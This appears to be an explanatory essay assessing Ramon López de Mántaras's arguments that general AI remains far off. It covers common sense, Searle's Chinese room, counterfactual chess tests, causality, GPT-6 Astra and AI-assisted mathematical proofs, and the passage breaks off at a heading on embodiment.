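# Ramon López de Mántaras on why general and superintelligent AI remain far off

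## Who López de Mántaras is and the distinctions he uses

Ramon López de Mántaras (born 1952) is a Spanish physicist and computer scientist who has worked in artificial intelligence (AI) since 1975. He founded the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of the CSIC, Spain's national research council, and is now an emeritus professor there. Since at least 2017 he has also written and lectured for the general public, mostly to argue that today's AI is far less intelligent than it looks.

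López de Mántaras considers building a machine with the general intelligence of a person a proper scientific goal, as hard as explaining the origin of life. He thinks present methods will not reach it, chiefly because machines lack the common-sense knowledge that people acquire by living in the world. He also thinks current dangers, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, deserve more attention than a future machine that outwits humanity. These claims are separate, so someone who expects general AI next year could still agree with him about surveillance.

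### His career

In his first research, for a 1977 doctorate in physics at Toulouse, López de Mántaras developed a method by which a computer learned to tell solid objects apart by touch, using an artificial hand shaped like a human one. He writes on his CV page, *Prof. Dr. Ramon Lopez de Mantaras*, that as far as he knows nobody had done this before. He then took a master's degree in computer science at Berkeley and a second doctorate, in the same subject, in Barcelona. Between those two degrees, at a research centre in the Basque Country, he built what he describes as Spain's first expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem. The system designed electrical power transformers.

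Much of his later work was in machine learning and case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar one in its memory and adapting the old answer. He and his colleagues used the method to get football-playing robots to pass the ball to each other. They also used it in SaxEx, a program that turned an inexpressive rendering of a jazz ballad into an expressive performance and could make "All of Me" sound joyful or sad. In 2018 he received the Julio Rey Pastor prize, Spain's national research award for mathematics and information technology.

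This history partly explains his outlook. He began his research with a robot hand, which may be why he thinks intelligence needs a body. He then spent decades on methods that have little to do with today's chatbots, and he objects when people treat chatbots as the whole of AI. In a 2023 interview with Terminàlia, a Catalan journal of terminology, he pointed out that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, combines thirty-two different algorithms. His concern about misuse extends to his own work, and on his CV page he forbids any military use of the results in his publications.

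López de Mántaras founded the IIIA but was not its first director. In 1985 the president of the CSIC commissioned him to start an AI group at a research centre in Blanes, on the Catalan coast, according to IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021). That group grew into the IIIA, which officially opened in 1994 on the campus of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. He directed it from October 2007 to April 2019. Biographies tend to call him its "founder and former director", as ELLIS Alicante's *Ramón López de Mántaras* does, which could suggest that he was the first to direct it. An older biography, Fundación Bankinter's *Ramon López de Mántaras*, still lists him as deputy director.

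### Specific and general AI

López de Mántaras relies most on the distinction between specific and general AI. Specific AI performs one task or a narrow family of tasks, while general AI (AGI) would have the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. His usual example is chess. In *The Future of AI*, a BBVA OpenMind essay from about 2018, he notes that a program of grandmaster strength cannot play checkers, a much simpler game, unless somebody writes a separate program for it. A human chess player learns checkers in minutes because knowledge of one board game carries over to the other. In *Artificial intelligence is not around the corner*, a 2017 interview with the Spanish bank BBVA, he also notes that some systems diagnose better than a doctor but have no general medical knowledge.

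In the slides for his talk *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?*, López de Mántaras (2024) still classified every success of AI as specific AI, from AlphaFold and the control of fusion reactors to robots on Mars and virtual assistants.

That is plainly right for a chess program, but much harder to defend for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A single model translates, writes code, summarises contracts and answers questions about medicine without being redesigned between tasks. López de Mántaras (2022), in *Intel·ligència artificial*, partly anticipated this in an article published the year ChatGPT launched. He thought it possible in the medium term to build more general systems that do several tasks excellently, and guessed that they would very possibly combine learning from data with logical reasoning. The breadth of the first chatbots, though,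 came almost entirely from learning on data.

His definition of general AI varies. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, the target is a general intelligence similar to a human's. In *100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial* (2024), his book of a hundred short chapters for general readers, a general AI is one that can carry out a wide range of very different tasks. In the Terminàlia interview, he equates it with a single algorithm able to carry out any task, and says that none exists. Current language models arguably meet the book's definition, but not even humans meet the interview's. Whether he is right that general AI is still very far off, a claim he also makes in the book, therefore depends a good deal on which definition he means. He returns most often to the human comparison, and it is the fairest one to hold him to.

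### Weak and strong AI

López de Mántaras is careful to distinguish general AI from strong AI, which many people treat as the same thing. The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms weak and strong AI in 1980. Strong AI is a computer that has a mind rather than simulating one. Weak AI covers programs that carry out particular tasks, or help researchers test ideas about how the mind works, without having mental states.

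Searle used a thought experiment to argue that strong AI is impossible. He imagined himself in a room, receiving Chinese characters and using a rulebook to choose which characters to send back. People outside might take him for a fluent speaker, although he would understand nothing. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that running the right program can therefore never be enough to have a mind.

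López de Mántaras (2018) writes in *Towards Artificial Intelligence* that a strong AI would have to be general, but that an AI could show general intelligence without being a mind, and so without being strong. He asserts that strong AI must be general more than he argues for it. Many animals plausibly have minds without anything like the breadth of human intelligence, so the claim holds only if "mind" means a mind like ours.

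The second half matters more for the rest of his case. It defines general AI by what a machine can do, which tests can at least partly measure, rather than by consciousness or other mental states. A reader could therefore accept Searle's whole argument and still expect general AI soon. López de Mántaras has not always kept to this distinction. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, his September 2026 comment on the language model GPT-6 Astra, he treats "a thinking mind" and general AI as the same thing.

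### Symbolic AI and a hypothesis open to experiment

He also distinguishes between two traditions for building such a machine, which have divided AI since its beginnings. Symbolic AI, which gained prestige first, works from the top down. Programmers describe the world in a formal language based on mathematical logic, and the program reasons over those descriptions or searches through possible solutions, trying the promising ones first.

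Aristotle's syllogisms show why a machine might be able to reason by manipulating symbols. From "all B are C" and "all A are B" it follows that all A are C, whatever the letters stand for, so a machine can draw the conclusion from the symbols alone. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented Logic Theorist, a program that worked this way. López de Mántaras recounts in his book that it proved 38 of 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

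In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon generalized the idea behind such programs, proposing that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system holds a set of symbols and can combine them into larger structures. It also has processes that create, store and compare symbols and change the relations between them. The symbols are physical because something material carries them, such as electronic circuits in a computer or networks of nerve cells in a person.

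In this claim, "sufficient" means that a symbol system can have general intelligence if it is programmed correctly, and "necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, is a symbol system. If both parts are true, it doesn't matter whether the system is made of silicon or cells, as long as it can process symbols.

López de Mántaras neither accepts nor rejects the hypothesis. He writes in *Towards Artificial Intelligence* that only the scientific method can confirm or refute it, and he defines AI as the discipline that tries to do so by finding out whether a properly programmed computer can behave with general intelligence. He differs in this from critics who judged the question without experiments, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1965 compared AI to the alchemists' attempt to turn lead into gold. He has more sympathy with Alan Turing, the British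 mathematician who laid the foundations of computing and showed that one universal machine can imitate any other machine. López de Mántaras argues in his book that people are very complex machines made of molecules, so it is reasonable to think, as Turing did, that a universal machine should be able to emulate human intelligence.

One computer with general intelligence would show that symbol systems are sufficient, but seventy years without one is only weak evidence against this, because the next program might succeed. To refute the claim that symbol systems are also necessary, somebody would have to build an intelligent machine that is not a symbol system, and whether a machine qualified would depend on what counts as a symbol.

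### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks, which López de Mántaras usually calls connectionist AI, work from the bottom up. The hope is that intelligence will emerge from the joint activity of a great many simple units. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the basic unit in 1943. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

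output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise

A unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1 and each given a weight of 1, computes "and" if its threshold is 1.5, because it produces a 1 only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes "or", because one active input is enough. In a network, the outputs of some units are connected to the inputs of others. Researchers train the network by adjusting the weights until it gives the right outputs for a set of examples, so nobody has to write the rules down.

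He doubts that these networks closely resemble the brain. Real neurons are far more complicated than the formula, and in *Towards Artificial Intelligence* he adds that 90% of brain cells are glial cells, which no network model includes. That figure is out of date, since counts published from 2009 onwards found roughly equal numbers of glial cells and neurons. The differences between networks and brains still justify doubting anyone who promises a replica of the brain, but they are a poor reason to doubt that a machine could reach intelligence by some other route.

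In the BBVA OpenMind essay, López de Mántaras calls neural networks compatible with Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis. This depends on a generous reading of the hypothesis, under which almost any program on a digital computer would qualify as a symbol system. A neural network with general intelligence would then prove Newell and Simon at least half right. On a stricter reading, symbols must be explicit items that stand for things, like the terms in a logical formula, and the same network would count against the hypothesis.

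A large language model is a very large neural network. During pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers and actions that succeed or that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of that name to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend).

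When López de Mántaras explained these models to Terminàlia, he described only word prediction. That was a common description in 2023, but it leaves out the stage in which a model learns from whether its answer worked. That stage has become more important since.

### His main statements, 2017 to 2026

López de Mántaras made most of his arguments before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. They were about much weaker systems than the ones he now applies them to.

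Before ChatGPT:

- 2017: he promotes the Barcelona Declaration on AI with the researcher Luc Steels.
- 2017: he publishes *Inteligencia artificial*, an introduction for general readers, with Pedro Meseguer.
- August 2017: he tells BBVA that open-ended dialogue with real depth of meaning is decades away.
- 2018: in *Towards Artificial Intelligence*, submitted in December 2017, he calls common sense the fundamental requirement for human-like AI.
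- About 2018: in the BBVA OpenMind essay he writes that research has hardly advanced at all towards general AI.
- June 2019: in a press release from CSIC (2019) he says that nobody yet knows how to give machines common sense.
- July 2020: in *El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* ("The new clothes of artificial intelligence") he warns that people are leaving weighty decisions to machines that understand nothing.
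- 2022: in *Intel·ligència artificial* he argues that the real problems of AI are already here.

After ChatGPT:

- 2023: he tells Terminàlia that language models learn the form of words and have no way to learn their meaning.
- September 2023: in the Catalan original of *100 cosas*, which came out in Spanish a year later, he maintains that general AI is still very far off, whatever some people say about generative AI.
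- 2024: in his slides he says that generative AI leads away from general AI.
- January 2026: in the abstract of a lecture, *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?*, he argues that a machine needs a body to understand the world.
- September 2026: in his reaction to GPT-6 Astra he dismisses talk of general AI as marketing.

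## Common sense, understanding and cause

López de Mántaras thinks the main obstacle to general AI is common sense. In his 2024 slides, he describes common-sense knowledge as practical knowledge of obvious things, which everybody shares and picks up by living. For example, we know that to move an object tied to a string, we should pull the string rather than push it. If a friend pricks an apple with a needle, pulls the needle out and says "it had a hole", we know at once that the hole is in the apple. We also know that parents are older than their children and that dead people do not come back to life. He thinks there are many millions of facts like these.

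Using such facts takes some reasoning, even though it happens quickly, so he does not equate common sense with System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. He also separates it from expert knowledge, which people learn from books and teachers, such as the fact that light atomic nuclei release energy when they fuse. Common-sense facts, such as that you can't push with a string, are rarely written down, so for decades expert knowledge was easier to give a computer. In a talk from around 2011, quoted by Vice, he said the most important lesson of AI so far might be that diagnosing diseases and playing grandmaster chess had turned out relatively easy, while the tasks that seemed easiest had turned out hardest.

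### Why he thinks word prediction is not enough

His argument that language models understand nothing has three premises:

1. Understanding language requires common-sense knowledge.
2. Common-sense knowledge comes from lived experience.
3. Learning to predict words does not supply it.

In his 2020 essay, López de Mántaras told a short story to show how much ordinary language leaves out. Juan has no cash. On Friday after dinner, he takes his card to the only cash machine in his village, but the machine is out of order and swallows the card. On the way home he meets a friend, and they go to the village bar for a beer. They have more than one, and Juan gets home rather merry.

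A reader fills in a good deal:

- The card is a bank card, and Juan got no money.
- The village is very small.
- Bars charge for drinks, so the friend paid, or the owners knew Juan and let him pay later.
- Beer contains alcohol, which can make people euphoric, and Juan drank a little more than he should have.
- He came home late without his card and could not get it back before Monday.

Reaching the conclusion about Monday requires recognising that the machine has kept the card, only the bank can open the machine, it is Friday night, and banks close at weekends. López de Mántaras wrote that no existing language-processing system could make these inferences.

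That is no longer true. Current language models easily answer questions about such stories. Anyone can check this by giving a model the paragraph, preferably with the details changed, because the original was published in 2020 and may be in its training data. The story still makes a good case that understanding language requires common sense, but the argument's other two premises have problems.

Children learn about string by pulling toys, but there may be other ways to learn about it. López de Mántaras came close to saying so himself in the talk that Vice quotes. He pointed out that encyclopedias don't generally mention that water flows downhill but nearly ten thousand websites do, which is why people considered the internet the best available store of common-sense knowledge. Language models train on a large part of that store, and some predictions are hard to get right without the relevant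 fact. A model that has to continue "I pricked the apple with a needle, and now there is a hole in the" will make fewer errors if its weights reflect what needles do to apples.

In *Myths and realities of artificial intelligence* (2023), an essay for Barcelona City Council's magazine, he granted that nobody could say for sure whether common sense was emerging in language models, because they are too complex and opaque. He did not believe it could emerge, however large the models became, because he thought the problem was too complicated to solve by calculating the next word. He states this disbelief more than he argues for it, and if the models are too opaque for anyone to tell whether they have common sense, he cannot rule it out either.

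López de Mántaras gave a better argument in the Terminàlia interview. Following the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, he divides language into the signifier, or form of a word, and the signified, its meaning. He says models train only on signifiers and so have no access to meanings. But in the same interview he says these models also train on images and speech, which give them more than word forms to learn from. They have also evidently learned to answer questions about string, whether or not they grasp meaning.

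### Easy questions and visual mistakes

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

The exam is harder for models than a random collection of easy questions. Researchers at Google built it from new questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for failures that an ordinary person would find absurd.

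A person who knows that you pull a string gets it right consistently, so the 86% suggests that models' knowledge of this kind is less reliable than people's. However, given four tries, the five best models succeeded on every group of related questions, which is hard to explain if they have no common sense at all.

The exam is a rough guide to common sense, since only 24 of its 544 questions fall under common-sense and physical reasoning or under cause and effect. One reason may be that models now get few such questions wrong. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with it than with text. One question shows coffee mugs, and models must count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

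His criticism holds up best on vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine, and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and coding, solved three. Three people averaged 96%. Counting loops depends more on looking carefully than on knowing how string behaves, but López de Mántaras would probably dispute that distinction. He argued in 2020 that people's ability to analyse an image is inseparable from abstraction, language and common sense. In machines it seems quite separable, because these models reason well despite seeing badly.

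People also make systematic mistakes about everyday situations. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants who got an everyday reasoning question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong the second time, so inattention and guessing cannot fully explain their errors. Different language models made many of the same errors on the same questions. A consistent mistake is therefore poor evidence that a person or model lacks common sense.

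### The chess test

López de Mántaras's most concrete evidence that models recite rather than reason comes from a counterfactual test, which takes a familiar task and changes one rule. A model should do much worse on the changed task if it recalls examples from its training data, but not if it reasons.

In the version in López de Mántaras's slides, GPT-4 has to classify a chess opening as legal or illegal. In his example, White and Black take turns moving pawns to e4, e6, d3 and d5. White then moves a bishop from f1 to e2, and Black moves a bishop from f8 to c5. All of these moves are legal. White's first pawn move emptied e2, one diagonal step from f1, and Black's bishop has a clear diagonal through e7 and d6. GPT-4 classified about 90% of such openings correctly.

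Now the knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the question is whether the knights on f1 and f8 can go to e2 and c5. They cannot, because a knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side. From f1 it can reach at most d2, e3, g3 and h2, and from f8 at most d7, e6, g6 and h7. The opening looks almost the same on the page but breaks the rules at White's third move. GPT-4's accuracy on openings like this fell to 54%, when guessing would give 50%.

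Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, devised the test and measured the exact figures, 87.8% and 53.6%. They used 400 openings, half of them legal only under the normal rules and half legal only with the pieces swapped. At that sample size, 53.6% is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. They also asked GPT-4 where the knights and bishops now started, and it answered correctly every time, so it had taken in the new rule but could not apply it.

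López de Mántaras treats this as settling whether models reason or recite, but Wu and colleagues concluded that the two can coexist. Chess was one of 11 tasks, and GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the others. On logic problems whose premises contradicted common sense, its accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 82.7%. On two-digit addition it fell from 98.2% in base 10 to 38.6% in base 9, but 16 worked examples raised the base 9 score to 88.4%. The researchers did not test people, but guessed that they would manage the altered tasks if they had enough time.

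The study tested a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so its result is dated. But models still lose accuracy on newer tests that alter familiar tasks in other ways. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems, and their average accuracy fell from 55% to 44% when the problems included a red herring. Their answers were just as consistent across repeated rounds, so asking again would not have exposed the mistakes.

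*RetroChessBench* (2026) uses the normal rules of chess, but the model has to work out from a position what must have happened earlier in the game. GPT-6 Astra failed five of the tasks in all four attempts, including two in which it could run code. These are composed chess problems that would defeat most people, and the researchers selected the tasks using failures they had already observed, so the result doesn't show how often Astra would fail in general.

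All this fits Wu and colleagues' view better than López de Mántaras's. Models do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, but they can often still complete them. AI has also since been the first to prove some mathematical theorems, which recitation cannot explain.

### The rooster and the sunrise

López de Mántaras wrote in 2020 that deep learning detects correlations but not causes, so it cannot learn that the sunrise makes the rooster crow and not the other way round. He credits the point to Judea Pearl and Adnan Darwiche, AI researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. Bankinter Innovation Foundation's *Physical AI and Common Sense*, a summary of a more recent discussion he took part in, also says that AI systems rely solely on correlations.

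Suppose somebody looks into a farmyard 200 times, at various hours, and notes what is happening. The numbers are invented:

| | Rooster crowing | Rooster silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sun rising | 90 | 10 |
| Sun not rising | 10 | 90 |

In the account where sunrise causes crowing, the sun was rising half the time, and the rooster crowed on 90% of those occasions and 10% of the others. The account where crowing causes sunrise uses the same percentages with the roles swapped. Both give the same frequencies for the four combinations of sunrise and crowing, so more observations of this kind would not decide between them. Noting the times might even mislead the observer, because roosters often start before the sun is up.

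Silencing the rooster would decide it. Suppose the farmer keeps it quiet during another 200 checks. If sunrise causes crowing, the sun should still be rising in about 100 of them. If crowing causes sunrise, it should be rising in only about 20. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks something that a person brings about instead of merely observing:

P(sunrise | rooster silent) = 0.1 on both accounts

P(sunrise | do(rooster silent)) = 0.5 if sunrise causes crowing, and 0.1 if crowing causes sunrise

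López de Mántaras is therefore right that a record of what happens together cannot, without further assumptions, show what causes what. But this is a limit of the data, and it applies equally to a person who has only that record. A language model has much more to draw on, because its training text includes many statements about causes and reports of experiments in which somebody did the equivalent of silencing the rooster. A model can also carry out small experiments itself, for example by changing a line of code and running the program again.

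In his 2023 essay for Barcelona City Council he went further, writing that deep learning systems can learn only symmetric functions, particularly correlations. Correlation is indeed symmetric, since sunrise correlates with crowing exactly as much as crowing does with sunrise. Neural networks have no such limit, though, and one of McCulloch and Pitts's simple units is enough to prove it. Give the unit weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0:

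output = 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The function outputs 1 for inputs of 1 and 0 but 0 for inputs of 0 and 1, so it is not symmetric. A language model must also be sensitive to order, or it would continue "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" in the same way. This removes his reason for thinking that a network cannot have knowledge of causes, though it does not give a network that knowledge.

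Experiments show that AI models can reason about causes, but unreliably. *CounterBench* (2025) tested models on formal questions about what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both released in 2024, averaged just under 90%, but only when using a reasoning method the researchers supplied. Open-ended questions are harder. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), models had to follow the consequences of an imagined change through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 65, well short of full marks, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where consequences tend to follow more stable rules.

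### Competence without comprehension

López de Mántaras sums up present-day AI with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which means performing a task well without understanding it, as a pocket calculator does. In 2020 he suggested that the phrase could serve as a definition of AI, and he used it again in the announcement of his January 2026 lecture.

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett argued that evolution produces competence without comprehension, as in termites that build elaborate mounds without a plan. He thought human comprehension was built out of such competences and came in degrees. On this more hopeful view, a machine that kept gaining competence might end up with some comprehension too.

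López de Mántaras uses Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers in Chinese by following a rulebook, to argue that today's machines have no understanding. He writes that time has proved Searle right, and that the room no more understands Chinese than Google Translate understands the texts it translates.

Philosophers have disputed Searle's argument since 1980. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands it either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program might then amount to a second mind, which the man knows nothing about.

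In the robot reply, the program runs in a machine with cameras and arms, so its symbols connect to things in the world. Searle objected that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. According to the other minds reply, we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should hold machines to the same standard. Searle thought this missed the point because he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it.

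López de Mántaras cannot easily accept Searle's whole position, because he believes that a body could give a machine's symbols meaning, which is essentially the robot reply. If Searle's answer to that reply is right, a body won't help. If it is wrong, the Chinese room shows at most that a program without a body doesn't understand, and López de Mántaras needs a separate argument for why the body matters. Dennett is also an awkward ally, since he was one of Searle's most persistent critics and defended the systems reply.

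### Whether any test could count against him

In *The problem of anthropomorphizing artificial intelligence*, López de Mántaras compares a language model's apparent understanding to the Müller-Lyer illusion. Arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after we learn that they are equal. The comparison explains why a fluent chatbot is so persuasive. But we know the lines are equal only because we can measure them, so he needs some way of measuring understanding to call a model's understanding an illusion.

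López de Mántaras wrote in his 2024 slides that the counterfactual test shows whether models reason or recite. If GPT-4's 54% on altered chess openings was evidence that it did not reason, then judging them as accurately as normal openings is evidence that a model does. He also offered Juan's story as something a machine without common sense could not follow, so a model that follows it gives evidence of common sense.

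In the Terminàlia interview, López de Mántaras accepts that language models understand if understanding means only producing text that people find coherent. He rightly considers that definition superficial. But understanding can mean more than that without requiring a conscious mind. A system understands something in a sense that matters for general AI if it can work out why Juan has to wait until Monday, apply a changed rule and predict what happens when the rooster is silent. López de Mántaras himself defines general AI by what a machine can do.

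If understanding is judged by performance, today's models understand a good deal, though less reliably than people and with particular trouble with visual input. By that standard, López de Mántaras is wrong to say that AI understands "absolutely nothing". He may instead mean a kind of understanding that performance cannot reveal. In that case, no test result could disprove his claim, but the failures he cites couldn't support it either.

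## General intelligence and the need for a body

López de Mántaras mostly judges generality by whether a machine can apply what it learned in one task to another. The chess program in his example, which cannot play checkers, fails this test outright. He thinks AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), did little better. In his 2020 essay, he pointed out that it needed a separate neural network for each game and had to learn each game from scratch. Knowing chess did not help it learn shogi, even though the two games are similar. His own group had made a start on this problem in work published in 2015. They taught one robot to balance a double pendulum and passed its knowledge to a second robot, which learned to walk sooner as a result.

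In the BBVA OpenMind essay, he also describes a network that learns Go, then learns to tell dogs from cats, and can no longer play Go. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and he considers it powerful proof that such systems do not learn in the human sense.

A single artificial neuron shows how learning a new skill can erase an old one. With two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it computes "and", because both inputs must be active to pass the threshold. If training raises both weights to 2, one active input is enough, so the neuron computes "or" instead. A large network has room for both skills, but if it is trained only on the new one, nothing in ordinary training protects the weights that the old one depends on.

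Current language models pass the test of breadth, since one model handles code, mathematics and dozens of languages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, much as a chess player might have to pick up checkers.

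Developers mostly work around forgetting by mixing all the tasks together in training and usually leaving the weights alone once a model is in use. A model can learn a new game during a conversation, but that learning carries over to later conversations only if a program saves notes for the model to reread. López de Mántaras wrote in the BBVA OpenMind essay that a general AI would have to keep learning throughout its existence, and today's models do this poorly.

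López de Mántaras's hardest test is whether a household robot can learn to load a dishwasher. It would have to leave the phones and newspapers on the table, find the plates hidden in the sink, judge by sight what might break, and cope with a child running in. He wrote in 2020 that absolutely nobody in AI knew how to solve these problems, even for a single kitchen. AI's high scores in mathematics and coding are weak evidence that anyone has solved them since.

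### His answer to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might come to see the model as the arrival of general AI, as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He added that he personally thought OpenAI had achieved general AI, although NDTV noted that the company's official documentation for Astra does not declare this.

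López de Mántaras called this a marketing strategy to attract venture capital. OpenAI does have money at stake. TechRadar observed that the company published a statement of its vision for AI on the same day it confidentially filed for a stock market listing. But a company can have a financial motive and still be right, so he needs other arguments.

One of López de Mántaras's arguments is that Astra handles only the form of language, with no connection to meaning. Even if that is true, it does not rule out general AI, because he has defined general AI by what a machine can do.

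López de Mántaras also cites Astra's mixed benchmark results, noting that Anthropic's Claude 5.1 still led on some measures of software development and that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some other tests. Losing to another AI doesn't show how either compares with people. Doing worse than its predecessor does suggest that Astra's abilities are uneven, but people's abilities are uneven too.

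He also argues that some of Astra's most spectacular results depend on added tools, memory and components that work differently from a language model. He concludes that Astra is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logical reasoning, and that it is "therefore" nothing like general AI.

This contradicts his earlier essays. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, he expected the most important research to be on hybrid systems that combine deep learning with reasoning from knowledge and memory. In 2020, he welcomed proposals to add memory and reasoning to neural networks and called combining reasoning and learning indispensable for progress towards general AI. If Astra is such a hybrid, OpenAI has taken the route he recommended.

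He could reply that he meant a deeper kind of integration. The essays call for a single design that joins explicit knowledge of objects, actions and causes to perception and learning, and a language model that runs a calculator has nothing like that. The distinction is fair, but it means that Astra is not neuro-symbolic in his sense, so he can't use the label against it. Or he might mean only that the language model does not deserve all the credit. That is true, but the question is whether the whole system, including its tools, is generally intelligent, just as we let a mathematician use paper when we judge her ability.

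### OpenAI's definition and his

López de Mántaras says general AI is a problematic concept because people define it in so many ways. OpenAI has historically defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. López de Mántaras usually means something closer to the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence.

A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose a system did most paid work better than the people now doing it, but could not learn an unfamiliar job without months of retraining by engineers. It would meet only OpenAI's definition. A robot that could learn whatever an ordinary person can, but never did it better, would meet only López de Mántaras's.

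He is right that good benchmark scores and impressive demonstrations are not enough to meet OpenAI's definition. The definition concerns work, so the evidence has to come from a wide range of real jobs done with little supervision. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified, which is odd when announcing that a company has reached its main goal.

### Discoveries in mathematics

The Bankinter Innovation Foundation's account of his views makes the stronger claim that current AI systems can only extrapolate from patterns in earlier data, and cannot make discoveries on their own or form hypotheses from direct experience. The claim about discoveries is wrong, because AI systems have made them in mathematics.

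In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture gave a condition under which a transformation built from polynomials could always be undone by another such transformation. According to Quanta Magazine, AI also discovered an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist, so it was not merely repeating the literature.

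OpenAI followed in October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of hundreds of results from an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems, out of about 4,000 the model had tried. It solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer considered normal for research mathematics. Slashdot noted in *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) that almost all the results came from one AI agent given one prompt. People chose the problems but mostly did not guide the model towards the answers.

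The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) for the standard estimate of that number, the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that, for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards:

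|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x

There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the estimate is too high by only about 130.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several proof checkers, some written independently in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

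Alpöge directed Claude's search, which began in a simpler area of mathematics and moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. The work took months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. OpenAI's results are therefore better evidence that a model can make discoveries with little help, as is an earlier episode in which Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a different new result and volunteered to write it up.

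Nobody yet understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a whole. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In *No. 035* (2026), Torres points out that the checks show that the statement is proved, but not why it is true. Human experts have, however, unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker version, according to *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) in Quanta Magazine.

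These proofs show that AI can find important things that nobody knew. They show much less about general intelligence, because mathematics suits a computer unusually well. Everything relevant can be written in symbols, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof without anyone running an experiment. López de Mántaras had made a similar point in the BBVA OpenMind essay, where he wrote that the first AI programs proved theorems and played chess because neither required any interaction with the surroundings. A machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't reliably wash dishes would be consistent with his view of intelligence.

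### Why he thinks intelligence needs a body

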